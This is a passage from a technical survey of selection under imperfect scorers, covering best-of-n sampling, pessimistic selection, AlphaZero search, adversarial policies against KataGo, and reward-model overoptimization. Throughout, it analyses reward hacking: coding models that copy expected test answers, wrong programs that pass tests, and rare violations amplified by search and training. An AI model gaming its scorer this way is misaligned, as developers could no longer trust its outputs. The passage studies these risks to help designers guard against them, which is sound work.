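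HedgeTune needs some true scores, which a designer might get from an expensive judge. The sample it is tuned on must also contain the mistakes that matter. A sample of 1,000 outputs will probably miss a type of cheating that occurs once in 10,000, and HedgeTune may then recommend an n large enough for that cheating to appear among the candidates.

### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how well any selection rule could do with an imperfect scorer. Their answer depends on the policy's *coverage*, which is how much probability it already gives to good outputs.

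They compare the selection rule with a target policy that the designer would like to match. The coverage coefficient C is the average, over outputs sampled from the target, of each output's probability under the target divided by its probability under the original policy. A higher C means worse coverage. If the original policy is right 1% of the time, and the target gives the same right answers in the same proportions but never a wrong one, C is 100.

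The scorer's error, ε, is the square root of its average squared error on the policy's own outputs, so ε can be small even when the scorer makes large errors on rare outputs. For example, if the scorer is perfect on 99% of outputs and off by 0.1 on the remaining 1%, ε is only 0.01. If the right answers are that 1%, the scorer's error is ten times ε on the outputs where accuracy matters most.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection rule, however much computation it uses, there are cases where it falls short of the target's true score by at least ¼ × √C × ε. With C = 100, ε = 0.01 and true scores between 0 and 1, this minimum shortfall is 0.025. The designer can reduce it by improving the policy or the scorer, but not by drawing more candidates.

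Best-of-n often does worse than this minimum. Huang and colleagues show that its shortfall is at most about C/n + √n × ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term covers the risk of not drawing a good candidate, and the second covers the risk of choosing one that the scorer overrates. Drawing more candidates reduces the first term but increases the second. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at 100 draws and 1 at 10,000, where the bound guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. They also prove that best-of-n loses at least about √n × ε on some problems, so the actual loss can grow with n.

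Choosing n well helps, but in the worst case the loss still shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible rule's loss is proportional to ε. With ε = 0.001, and again ignoring constants, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches the best possible rate if no output is far more likely under the target than under the policy.

Huang and colleagues designed a rule, InferenceTimePessimism, that achieves the best possible rate in general. Best-of-n puts all its weight on the top candidate, whereas the pessimistic rule draws n candidates and weights each one above a cutoff in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. It sets the cutoff so that the weights average 1. It then considers the candidates in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Raising the parameter β makes the rule more cautious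 by keeping the result closer to the original policy, while a small β concentrates the weight on the highest scores.

The pessimistic rule can raise an output's probability by a factor of at most about the maximum score divided by β. In best-of-n the limit is n, so searching more widely also raises the possible increase. Under the pessimistic rule, extra draws only bring the result closer to the distribution that β specifies. Suppose that the maximum score divided by β is 100 and copiers have a base rate of one in 10,000. The pessimistic rule then uses a copier at most about 1% of the time, however many programs the company draws, while best-of-n can use one up to 63% of the time at 10,000 draws. The cap for quantilizers also doesn't depend on the number of draws.

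Once n is large enough, the pessimistic rule's guaranteed minimum performance doesn't fall as n grows. Huang and colleagues describe this as performance not degrading with n, but actual performance can still decline if it starts above that minimum. Choosing β well requires knowing C and ε, and in practice designers have to tune it.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on three sets of questions, mostly in mathematics, with four reward models. With Phi-3-Mini as the language model and up to 8,192 draws, the difference was clearest on grade-school mathematics with the weakest reward model. There, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single draw, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. The pessimistic rule had the higher average in 8 of 12 combinations, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the pessimistic rule, because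 they used the best β they found for it but fixed n for best-of-n. They suspect that the gap was small because every answer was either right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts that best-of-n does well.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Huang and colleagues assume that scores have a maximum, but Kwa and colleagues consider scores without one. The outcome then depends on how quickly very high scores become rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example.

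Kwa and colleagues prove that if a policy's proxy scores have a heavy tail, another policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. They choose a high score t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for a constant c. The average score then rises by roughly c or more, because scores of at least t occur with probability c/t. As t increases, these scores become rarer, and with a heavy tail the KL divergence shrinks toward zero.

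For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 1% adds more than ten points to the average and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a score above 100,000 to 0.01% adds as much but requires only 0.0024 nats. If the chance of a score above t is instead e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed, each change requires about 10 nats.

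In the 0.0024-nat case, 99.99% of outputs come from the same distribution as before, so the average true score barely changes unless the outputs with extreme proxy scores also have extraordinarily high true scores. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A fixed limit on KL divergence therefore doesn't ensure that a higher proxy score brings a higher true score. Best-of-n could not copy this policy in practice, because the policy makes the extreme scores 100 billion times as likely and best-of-n would need at least that many draws to do the same.

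Kwa and colleagues consider a system that keeps only outputs scoring above a cutoff, which is close to what best-of-n does with a large n. If the scorer's errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the surviving outputs returns to the policy's own average as the cutoff rises, because an extremely high score is then almost always the result of one huge error. If the errors instead have a very light tail, like that of a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the surviving outputs grows without limit.

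Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models' scores on 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores seemed to have light tails, though one model's scores on the random sequences were ambiguous. Yet in earlier experiments, strong optimization against reward models had lowered true scores, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because errors depend on quality.

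They give an example in which quality is normally distributed and the scorer is exact for unusually good and unusually bad outputs. For outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, its errors have twice the spread of quality itself. A strict enough cutoff then keeps almost only middling outputs that the scorer overrates, because exact scores rarely get that high. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. As in the theory of Yano and colleagues, the winners come from the group with the larger spread.

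A scorer with a maximum avoids the problem of heavy-tailed errors. For example, a copier can't score more than 20 points on a suite of 20 tests. But a cap can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent whose rewards and penalties are capped has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use "heavy tail" in a different sense, to mean that many outputs score close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that a designer should then select cautiously, because selecting hard among many near-perfect scores mostly selects for scoring errors. If high scores are rare, they favor selecting harder, since cautious selection would often miss the few excellent outputs. Their method uses the top scores for each prompt to estimate which case applies, and adjusts between soft best-of-n and the pessimistic rule to match.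 In tests with up to 1,024 draws, best-of-n improved and then declined, the pessimistic rule leveled off early, and the adaptive method peaked higher than the pessimistic rule without the later decline.

Yano and colleagues argue that the overall distribution of scores isn't enough to determine whether best-of-n will keep improving. If the right answers fill the upper tail, it keeps improving even when that tail is heavy. The objection also applies to light tails, because a lone high score could belong to an excellent program or to a copier, and Hsu and colleagues use no information that would distinguish them.

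### Proposers that exploit the scorer

Most of these theories assume that each candidate is drawn from a fixed distribution and that some candidates score higher than they deserve by chance. They don't model a proposer that targets the scorer's weaknesses, such as a coding model that reads the test file and writes programs to pass only those tests.

With such a proposer, wrong answers might score higher on average than right ones, in which case accuracy falls from the second draw. This was true of only about 11% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined, but the answers in those cases came from models that were solving the problems rather than targeting the reward model. In an evolutionary search, programs that are wrong but score well can also become more common with each generation, because later programs build on the winners.

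The caps on probability still hold, and the minimum loss that Huang and colleagues proved already allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors. But ε is an average over the policy's outputs, so if the policy learns to exploit the scorer, ε rises along with the base rate of violations. A designer who measured ε before that happened would set β too low and select too aggressively.

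## Tree search in AlphaZero and related game systems

Best-of-n sampling scores each candidate once, so one large scoring error can cause a worse candidate to be chosen. Tree search visits a promising move many times, and each visit evaluates a new position that could follow from it. A rare move therefore has to pass more checks before the program plays it. But tree search also examines moves selectively, so it may never examine the rare move.

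### One search, step by step

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, the first version of AlphaGo to learn without human games. Its search, which AlphaZero uses nearly unchanged, builds a tree of positions connected by legal moves. For each move it stores the prior P, the number of visits n and a value estimate Q, which is the average of all evaluations made beyond that move. Values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

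The search consists of many *simulations*, each with three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program picks the move with the highest total of Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Here N is the number of visits so far to all the moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how widely the program explores. It repeats this at each position it reaches, until it arrives at one it hasn't evaluated.
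2. The neural network takes in the new position and returns a prior for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result. Each of these moves starts with no visits and a value of zero.
3. The program adds one visit to every move on the path and includes the new estimate in their averages, counting what is good for one player as bad for the other.

Researchers call the formula in the first step *PUCT*. The part after Q is a bonus, which is larger for moves that the network favors and the search has visited less. Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits, 80 of them to a move with a prior of 60% and a value of 0.10. That move's total is 0.10 + 0.11 = 0.21. An untried move with a prior of 1% has a total of 0 + 0.15 = 0.15, so the search picks the first move again. After 200 visits, 170 of them to the first move, its total has fallen to 0.17 and the untried move's has risen to 0.21,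 so the search tries the second move.

When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits. A move with one lucky evaluation has a high average but few visits. The search will visit it again, and if later evaluations are lower, its average will drop before it has enough visits to be chosen.

### A penalty for leaving the prior

DeepMind's engineers designed the PUCT formula by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. The share of visits that each move receives approaches the policy π that maximizes

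(average value under π) − λ × KL(prior, π).

The second term is a penalty for departing from the prior. Its weight λ is about c/√N, so the penalty weakens as the number of simulations N grows. With c = 1.5, λ falls from 0.15 at 100 simulations to 0.015 at 10,000.

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) derives the share of visits each move receives. The search always visits the move with the highest total of value Q plus bonus, and each visit shrinks that move's bonus, so the totals draw together. If they all equal some number u, each move's share of the visits is λP/(u − Q), where u is set so that the shares add up to 1. The paper gives the example of two slot machines that win 60% and 40% of the time and have equal priors. The search keeps playing the worse machine, but that machine's share of the plays shrinks in proportion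 to 1/√N, reaching about 1.2% after 10,000 plays with c = 1.

The KL divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the one usually applied to language models. It averages over the prior instead of the new policy. The penalty is therefore large when the new policy gives little probability to moves that had a high prior, but it hardly depends on how low the prior of the newly chosen move was. Suppose one move is better than all the others by 0.1, and the search has estimated the values accurately. With λ = 0.015, the formula gives that move 85% of the visits, whether its prior was 1% or 0.01%. With the usual direction and the same λ, its share would be 89% for a prior of 1% but only 7% for a prior of 0.01%.

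This penalty thus only weakly restricts a move with a low prior once simulations have shown that the move is good. The low prior has its effect earlier, by delaying those simulations. Grill and colleagues point out that the search may run a large number of simulations before it tries some moves even once. They also prove that if the ideal shares stay fixed, no move's actual share differs from its ideal share by more than (A − 1)/(A + N), where A is the number of legal moves and N is the number of simulations. For a Go position with 250 legal moves, this bound is 24 percentage points at 800 simulations and 2.4 at 10,000.

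Grill and colleagues then replaced the visit counts with the exact solution in a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of a game. They tested it on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions. The exact solution did much better with five simulations per move, when visit counts are crude because there are fewer visits than actions, but only slightly better with 50.

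### When the search first tries a rare move

An untried move has n = 0, so its bonus is c × P × √N, which grows as the search continues. The favorite's bonus shrinks, because its visits pile up. Let D be the gap between the favorite's value and the starting value of the untried move. Ignoring what is left of the favorite's bonus, the search tries the new move once c × P × √N exceeds D, which happens at about

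N = (D / (c × P))².

The table uses c = 1.5 and D = 0.1. Its third column adds the favorite's own bonus, assuming the favorite has the rest of the prior.

| Prior of the untried move | Simulations before the first visit, by the formula | With the favorite's bonus included | Average number of draws for best-of-n to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44 | 190 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 4,400 | 6,300 | 1,000 |
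| 0.01% | 440,000 | 460,000 | 10,000 |

A candidate that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many draws in best-of-n sampling, but about 100 times as many simulations in this search if its value starts below the favorite's, because the bonus grows only with the square root of N. If the untried move starts level with the favorite, the search tries it after about 1/P simulations, the same as the average for best-of-n. With a gap of 0.1, the number of simulations scales with 1/P² for priors well below 0.5%.

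AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training. At that budget, with a gap of 0.1, the search never tries a move with a prior below about 0.36%. In its chess match against Stockfish, AlphaZero had a minute per move, enough to examine about 4.8 million positions at its search speed. With the same gap, it would first try a move with a prior of 0.01% after about six seconds. To play that move, it must visit it more often than the old favorite, which would take about 12 seconds in total even if every later simulation went to the new move. With a gap of 0.4, the first visit would come only after about seven million simulations, more than the search can run in a minute.

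How long the search takes to try a low-prior move depends on the starting value of untried moves as well as on the quality of the moves. As a result, a low prior keeps a move out of the search mainly while the program is doing well. AlphaGo Zero starts every untried move at zero, halfway between a win and a loss. If the program is winning and its favorite move has a value of 0.8, the search first tries a move with a prior of 0.01% after about 28 million simulations. If the program is losing and its favorite has a value of −0.3, every untried move starts with a higher value than the favorite, so the search tries all the legal moves within a few hundred simulations.

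A single visit may also not be enough. If the first evaluation leaves the rare move 0.1 behind the favorite, the second visit comes after four times as many simulations as the first, and the third after nine times as many. Moves that pay off only after several steps therefore take extremely long to find. Suppose a plan needs two moves in a row, each with a prior of 1%, and each looks 0.1 worse than the alternatives until the plan is complete. Ignoring the opponent's replies, the search must visit the position between the two moves about 45 times before it tries the second one. By the simple formula, that takes about 90,000 simulations. A plan with three such moves takes about 360 billion. Best-of-n over complete plans would need 10,000 draws on average for two moves and a million for three. However, if the value network rates the position after the first move highly, the search follows the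 plan quickly.

Not every tree search needs a number of simulations that grows as 1/P². Frankston and Howard designed one that divides its simulations among the moves in proportion to their priors. A move with a prior of 0.01% then has a 10% chance of a visit in a search of 1,000 simulations and is nearly certain to get one by 10,000, so the number needed is again about 1/P. Their search is often more than 40 times as fast as AlphaZero's on a single position, because it can send positions to the network in large batches. In Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, training with it produced networks of the same quality in about a third of the time.

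This faster method is more vulnerable to the network's mistakes. Frankston and Howard fix the number of visits in advance and then apply the formula for the ideal shares. With 10,000 simulations and c = 1.5, a move with a prior probability of 0.01% may get one visit. If the network mistakenly rates that move 0.1 above the rest, the formula gives it about 85% of the probability. After the same evaluation, AlphaZero's search would visit the move again and usually expose the error.

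### Noise in training

When AlphaGo Zero plays itself to generate training data, it mixes random noise into the priors for moves at the current position. Each prior becomes 75% of the network's figure plus 25% of a random share drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of numbers that add up to 1. With the setting for Go, a few moves receive most of the noise and the rest receive almost none. Silver and colleagues added the noise so that the search could try any move but still reject bad ones.

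On a nearly empty Go board, the noise lifts any given neglected move above the 0.36% threshold in roughly 4% of searches, far more often than the network's prior alone would. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues spread the noise more evenly in chess and shogi, which have fewer legal moves.

Only the policy's low probabilities discourage the search from trying certain moves, and the noise deliberately weakens that restriction. In Go the designers want this, because trying an unlikely move in a simulated game does no harm. If a developer used the same method for an agent with real tools, it would also make the agent more likely to take actions that the policy had learned to avoid.

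### Moves 37 and 78

AlphaGo's move 37 is the best-known case of a search choosing a move with a very low prior. A Google post published just after the match gives the chance that a human would play the move as 1 in 10,000. The search's own prior was probably similar, because AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves, and the search took its priors from that human-trained network, as Bailey (2017) explains in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*

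Bailey infers that the move must have had a very high value to overcome such a low prior. AlphaGo estimated values with a value network and by playing quick games to the end. The policy for the quick games also came from human play, so Bailey credits the value network, which had learned from AlphaGo's games against itself. Bailey also notes that AlphaGo's search didn't necessarily try every legal move, so it might have missed this one. Google's post gives neither the number of simulations nor the move's estimated value, so outsiders can't work out how close AlphaGo came to missing it.

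We can't infer from one famous success how often a search adopts such an unlikely move, or how often the move is a mistake.

Lee won the fourth game with move 78. Google and Google DeepMind both put the chance of that move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. The Go commentator David Ormerod suggested that AlphaGo lost because its search had set aside the line of play that mattered. If he is right, the search overcame a low prior for move 37 but not for move 78. Neither company's account confirms this explanation.

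A low prior for move 78 also can't fully explain AlphaGo's mistake, because its poor reply came at move 79, when Lee's stone was already on the board. The low prior could have left AlphaGo unprepared, but the next search started from a position that included the stone. That search may have overlooked a later move with a low prior, or the value network may have misjudged the position. AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and the estimate collapsed only at move 87, which fits either explanation.

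AlphaGo persistently misjudged some positions. David Silver, who led its development, called these errors "delusions" and described how his team dealt with them in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, an interview with Communications of the ACM. The team collected 100 positions that AlphaGo misjudged, and AlphaZero, trained only by self-play, got all of them right. When the team restarted training from new random weights, the program corrected the same delusions in roughly the same order. More search in a single game would not have the same effect as this training, because the search relies on the network that has the delusion.

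### How much search adds, and what it can't repair

The AlphaGo Zero paper compares the full program with its network playing alone, always choosing the move with the highest prior. The network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search to beat the European champion and was rated 3,144. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. If the scale holds over so large a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

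The gap shows how much selection can improve on a policy when the scorer is good. It doesn't show that the search often plays very unlikely moves, since a program that frequently replaced the network's first choice with its second could also gain a great deal. To find out how often the search plays unlikely moves, researchers would need to record the network's prior probability for every move the search played.

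AlphaZero's search also reduces the effect of random errors in its network. Conventional chess programs assume that each player picks the best-rated move, which favors overrated moves at every level of the search (the winner's curse). Silver and colleagues note in the AlphaZero paper that the largest errors can therefore travel up the tree and determine the program's move. AlphaZero instead averages the evaluations of positions beyond each move, so errors tend to cancel unless the network makes the same mistake in all of those positions.

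Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a weakness in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary made only legal moves, but its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned moves that led KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones and then fail to protect it from capture. Amateurs can beat the adversary, so its wins over KataGo didn't come from playing Go well in general.

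They also cite a similar attack by Timbers and colleagues on a copy of AlphaZero. Both attacks became less successful when the victim searched more:

| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | No search | 100% |
| KataGo | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| Copy of AlphaZero | No search | 90% |
| Copy of AlphaZero | 800 | 65% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Making the search about 2,400 times as large raised its win rate against the adversary only from 4% to 28%. More search can correct value errors by reaching positions where the capture is obvious, but a shared error directs the search elsewhere until it is too late to prevent the capture.

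These win rates are worst-case figures because the adversary steers every game toward positions that KataGo misjudges. Such positions rarely arise in ordinary games.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. As a defense, they allowed KataGo to pass only when passing could no longer change the result. This stopped the attack and left KataGo about as strong as before. They then trained a new adversary against the defended version, and it learned the ring attack.

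The ring attack also worked on other Go programs that the adversary had never played, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. KataGo's developers later trained it against this kind of attack, but Wang and colleagues found that the new versions still had the core weakness.

### Copying the search into the policy

AlphaZero uses the results of each search to train its network. After a self-play game, the program has a record of each position, the share of visits that each move received, and who won. Training adjusts the network so that its priors move closer to the visit shares and its value estimates move closer to the actual results. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, the quantity that training minimizes is

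(z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.

Here z is the result of the game, v is the network's estimate of that result, π is the share of visits for each move and p is the move's prior. The first term of the loss corrects the value estimates. The second is smallest when the priors equal the visit shares. The next search starts from the improved priors, so a move that once took a long search to find can become the network's first choice.

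Ten hours into training, AlphaGo Zero favored a weak corner move in the opening. By 47 hours it most often played an invasion that human professionals also use, and later it preferred a new variation. Training also made KataGo's network strong enough to play at about the level of a top-100 European player without any search.

Copying can make the n-fold limit on best-of-n sampling compound. Take an idealized system that draws 16 candidates, keeps the winner and then trains the policy to reproduce the winners exactly. Suppose one kind of proposal starts with a base rate of 0.01% and always wins when it appears. Each round replaces the base rate p with 1 − (1 − p)^16:

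| Rounds of selection and copying | Base rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 99.9% |

Four rounds of best-of-16 have the same effect as a single best-of-65,536 (16⁴). A designer who checks only that n is 16 would expect at most a 16-fold increase. After the fourth round, the policy produces the proposal almost every time, even without further selection.

Real training is slower and less certain. In the first round, only about one batch in 625 contains the proposal, so a training run with 100 batches would miss it 85% of the time. A proposal that doesn't always win also becomes common more slowly. If it wins fewer than one in 16 of the batches it appears in, it does worse than an average candidate and becomes rarer with each round.

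AlphaZero's search can also make neglected moves rarer. A move that the search never tries gets no visits, so training lowers its prior, and the next search is even less likely to try it. With 800 simulations and the earlier assumptions, this happens to moves with priors below about 0.36%. The noise can reverse this decline. If it raises a good move's prior above the threshold in 4% of searches, and the move gets half the visits in each of those, its average share of visits in the training data is about 2%. Once the network has learned to give the move a 2% prior, the search can find it without noise.

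A developer can't assume that this kind of training preserves a low base rate of violations. A rare violation may disappear because the search never explores it, or become routine because it scores well in one noisy search. The developer can't tell which will happen by measuring the base rate before training.

### Surprising moves and forbidden ones

Games provide unusually clear evidence about search because the rules settle who has won, but for the same reason they offer little evidence about restrictions. Move 37, for example, was surprising but legal. The closest thing to reward hacking in these results is the first attack on KataGo, in which the adversary won without breaking any rule of the game it was playing. Under the computer scoring rules, KataGo got no credit for territory where the adversary still had stones, even though human players would normally agree to remove such stones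 as dead.

AlphaZero never considers illegal moves because its search tree contains only legal ones. Setting a forbidden move's prior to zero would not be enough to exclude it, although it would be in best-of-n sampling. In PUCT, a zero prior only removes the exploration bonus, and an untried move still starts with a value of zero. If the program is losing and its best move has a value of −0.3, the search would try the forbidden move first. A designer who wants to ban a move therefore has to remove it from the tree.

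## Experiments that raise the number of language-model candidates

Language-model answers rarely have an outcome as clear as the result of a game, so researchers studying how selection affects quality need a second measure that isn't used for selection. The cleanest experiments raise n without changing the model or the scorer, then grade the selected answers with the second measure. Any change in quality therefore comes from selection alone.

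### A learned verifier for school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They assembled GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, and kept 1,000 for testing. They trained a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters to write solutions, drew 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model of the same size on these marks to predict whether a solution is correct. At test time, the system returned the solution that this verifier rated highest, and its final answer was checked independently against the answer key.

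With 100 solutions per problem, the system slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues infer that very large batches contain wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Some of the verifier's training examples were also mislabeled, because a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct.

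Choosing the final answer by a vote among several of the highest-rated solutions improved results. With 100 solutions, a vote among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200 the best number was about 30. Best-of-n returns the highest-rated solution, so a single wrong solution that receives the verifier's highest rating determines the answer, whereas in a vote among 30 it is only one vote.

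Training can also remove rare candidates, including good ones. As Cobbe and colleagues trained their solution-writing model for more passes over the same problems, its accuracy on a single try improved. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries peaked within the first few passes and then fell, because the model became overconfident and its solutions less varied. They therefore stopped training it after two passes.

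### A curve for true reward

Most requests to a language model have no reference answer, and paying people to judge thousands of selected answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. A GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote answers to a broad range of instructions. For each instruction, the gold model scored the answer that a proxy model had scored highest.

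As n grew, the winners' proxy scores kept climbing, while their gold scores rose and later fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gain in gold score over a single draw with the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the policy. The constant α sets how fast selection improves the answers at first, and β sets how fast the scorer's errors cancel the improvement. They settled on this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, which is about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats, to test a prediction made in advance, and the formula held up.

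The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak comes at 50 draws, the formula gives 97% of the peak gain at 150 draws, about 55% at 10,000, and zero at about 340,000. For ordinary errors of this kind, using three times the best n therefore loses very little.

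Larger proxy models and more training comparisons both reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. A larger policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

Gao and colleagues also trained the policy by reinforcement learning against the same proxies. The gold score again rose and then fell, but it followed a different formula, d × (α − β log d), and the policy moved much further in KL divergence for the same change in score. Best-of-n would need about 30 trillion draws to match the divergence of a training run that moves the policy by 30 nats. The two methods gave much more similar results when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached the higher gold peak.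 Adding a penalty on KL divergence during training had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Later work supports the rise and fall more firmly than it supports the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fit the results well when GPT-4 judged quality, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of training comparisons without finding a law for its effect.

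The gold model is a stand-in for human judges. Gao and colleagues note that reward models may share errors, in which case a proxy would agree with the gold model more than with people. They also didn't expect their policies to be able to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and they caution that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

A developer can keep sampling programs from a language model until one passes a test suite. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much this can improve a weak model's results. They accepted programs that passed the unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, and then graded those programs with much larger hidden test suites for the same tasks. Most models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for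 each MBPP task.

Wrong programs that pass the tests limit how accurate a model can become through more attempts. Suppose 10% of a model's postage programs are right and another 5% are wrong but pass the company's tests. The company gets a right program 10% of the time with one attempt and 54% of the time with a limit of ten. With unlimited attempts, some program always passes, but it is right only about 67% of the time, because it is a random draw from the programs that pass. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt is therefore more accurate than the weaker model with any number of attempts.

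Weaker models in the experiment had a lower maximum accuracy. Their programs that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the hidden ones, and several models could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, and counted zero if nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this test, even though the score didn't penalize extra attempts. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. The right penalty depends on the application,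 and Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate it for any real product.

The same reasoning applies to a program that copies the expected answers. If the company accepts the first program that passes, a copier has no advantage over an honest program that also passes. With a base rate of one in 10,000 for copiers, and no limit on attempts, the chance that the company ends up with one depends on how often the model passes without copying:

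| Share of programs that pass without copying | Chance that the accepted program is a copier |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| None | 100% |

Under this rule, more attempts make a rare violation likely only on tasks the model can almost never complete honestly. Best-of-n is riskier if programs that copy score higher than honest ones.

Stroebl and colleagues examined ten of the wrong programs that passed the original tests and found ordinary bugs. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them to integers. The original tests contained only integers, so they didn't reveal the error. Others failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. Wrong programs that passed were also less likely than correct ones to follow the naming and layout rules in the prompt.

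### Reliable checkers

There is no such ceiling if the checker never accepts a wrong answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one right answer. One task was to prove 130 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Coverage kept growing with more samples, and with enough attempts Llama-3-8B-Instruct proved more of the statements than the much stronger GPT-4o did with one attempt at each. Because the Lean checker accepts only valid proofs, every gain in coverage also raised the system's success rate.

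Brown and colleagues found a large gap between coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, and success when the scorer was a learned model. On 128 competition mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They tried to pick out the right answers with a reward model, a majority vote, and a vote weighted by the reward model, but the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Accuracy leveled off at around 100 samples instead of falling, so an imperfect scorer doesn't always make large batches worse than small ones.

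The results for code look as good as those for proofs but are weaker evidence. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. But Brown and colleagues used the same unit tests to choose the programs and to grade them, so a wrong program that passed would count as a success. They found that 11.3% of the problems had unreliable tests, which could pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. More attempts make it more likely that a wrong program will pass these tests by luck. For 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, the tests also failed at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct.

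With enough attempts, even a model's rare mistake can match an error in the checker and be counted as correct. One arithmetic problem in the sample from GSM8K had a wrong answer in its key. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave that wrong answer in fewer than 10% of its attempts, so the problem was counted as solved. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave it in 10,000 attempts.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

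Designers who have only a learned scorer can try to make it more cautious. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026), Yu, Wu and Block lower the scores of answers unlike those the language model usually gives. They assume that a reward model is accurate on typical answers and makes its worst mistakes on unusual ones, which are more likely to appear in large batches.

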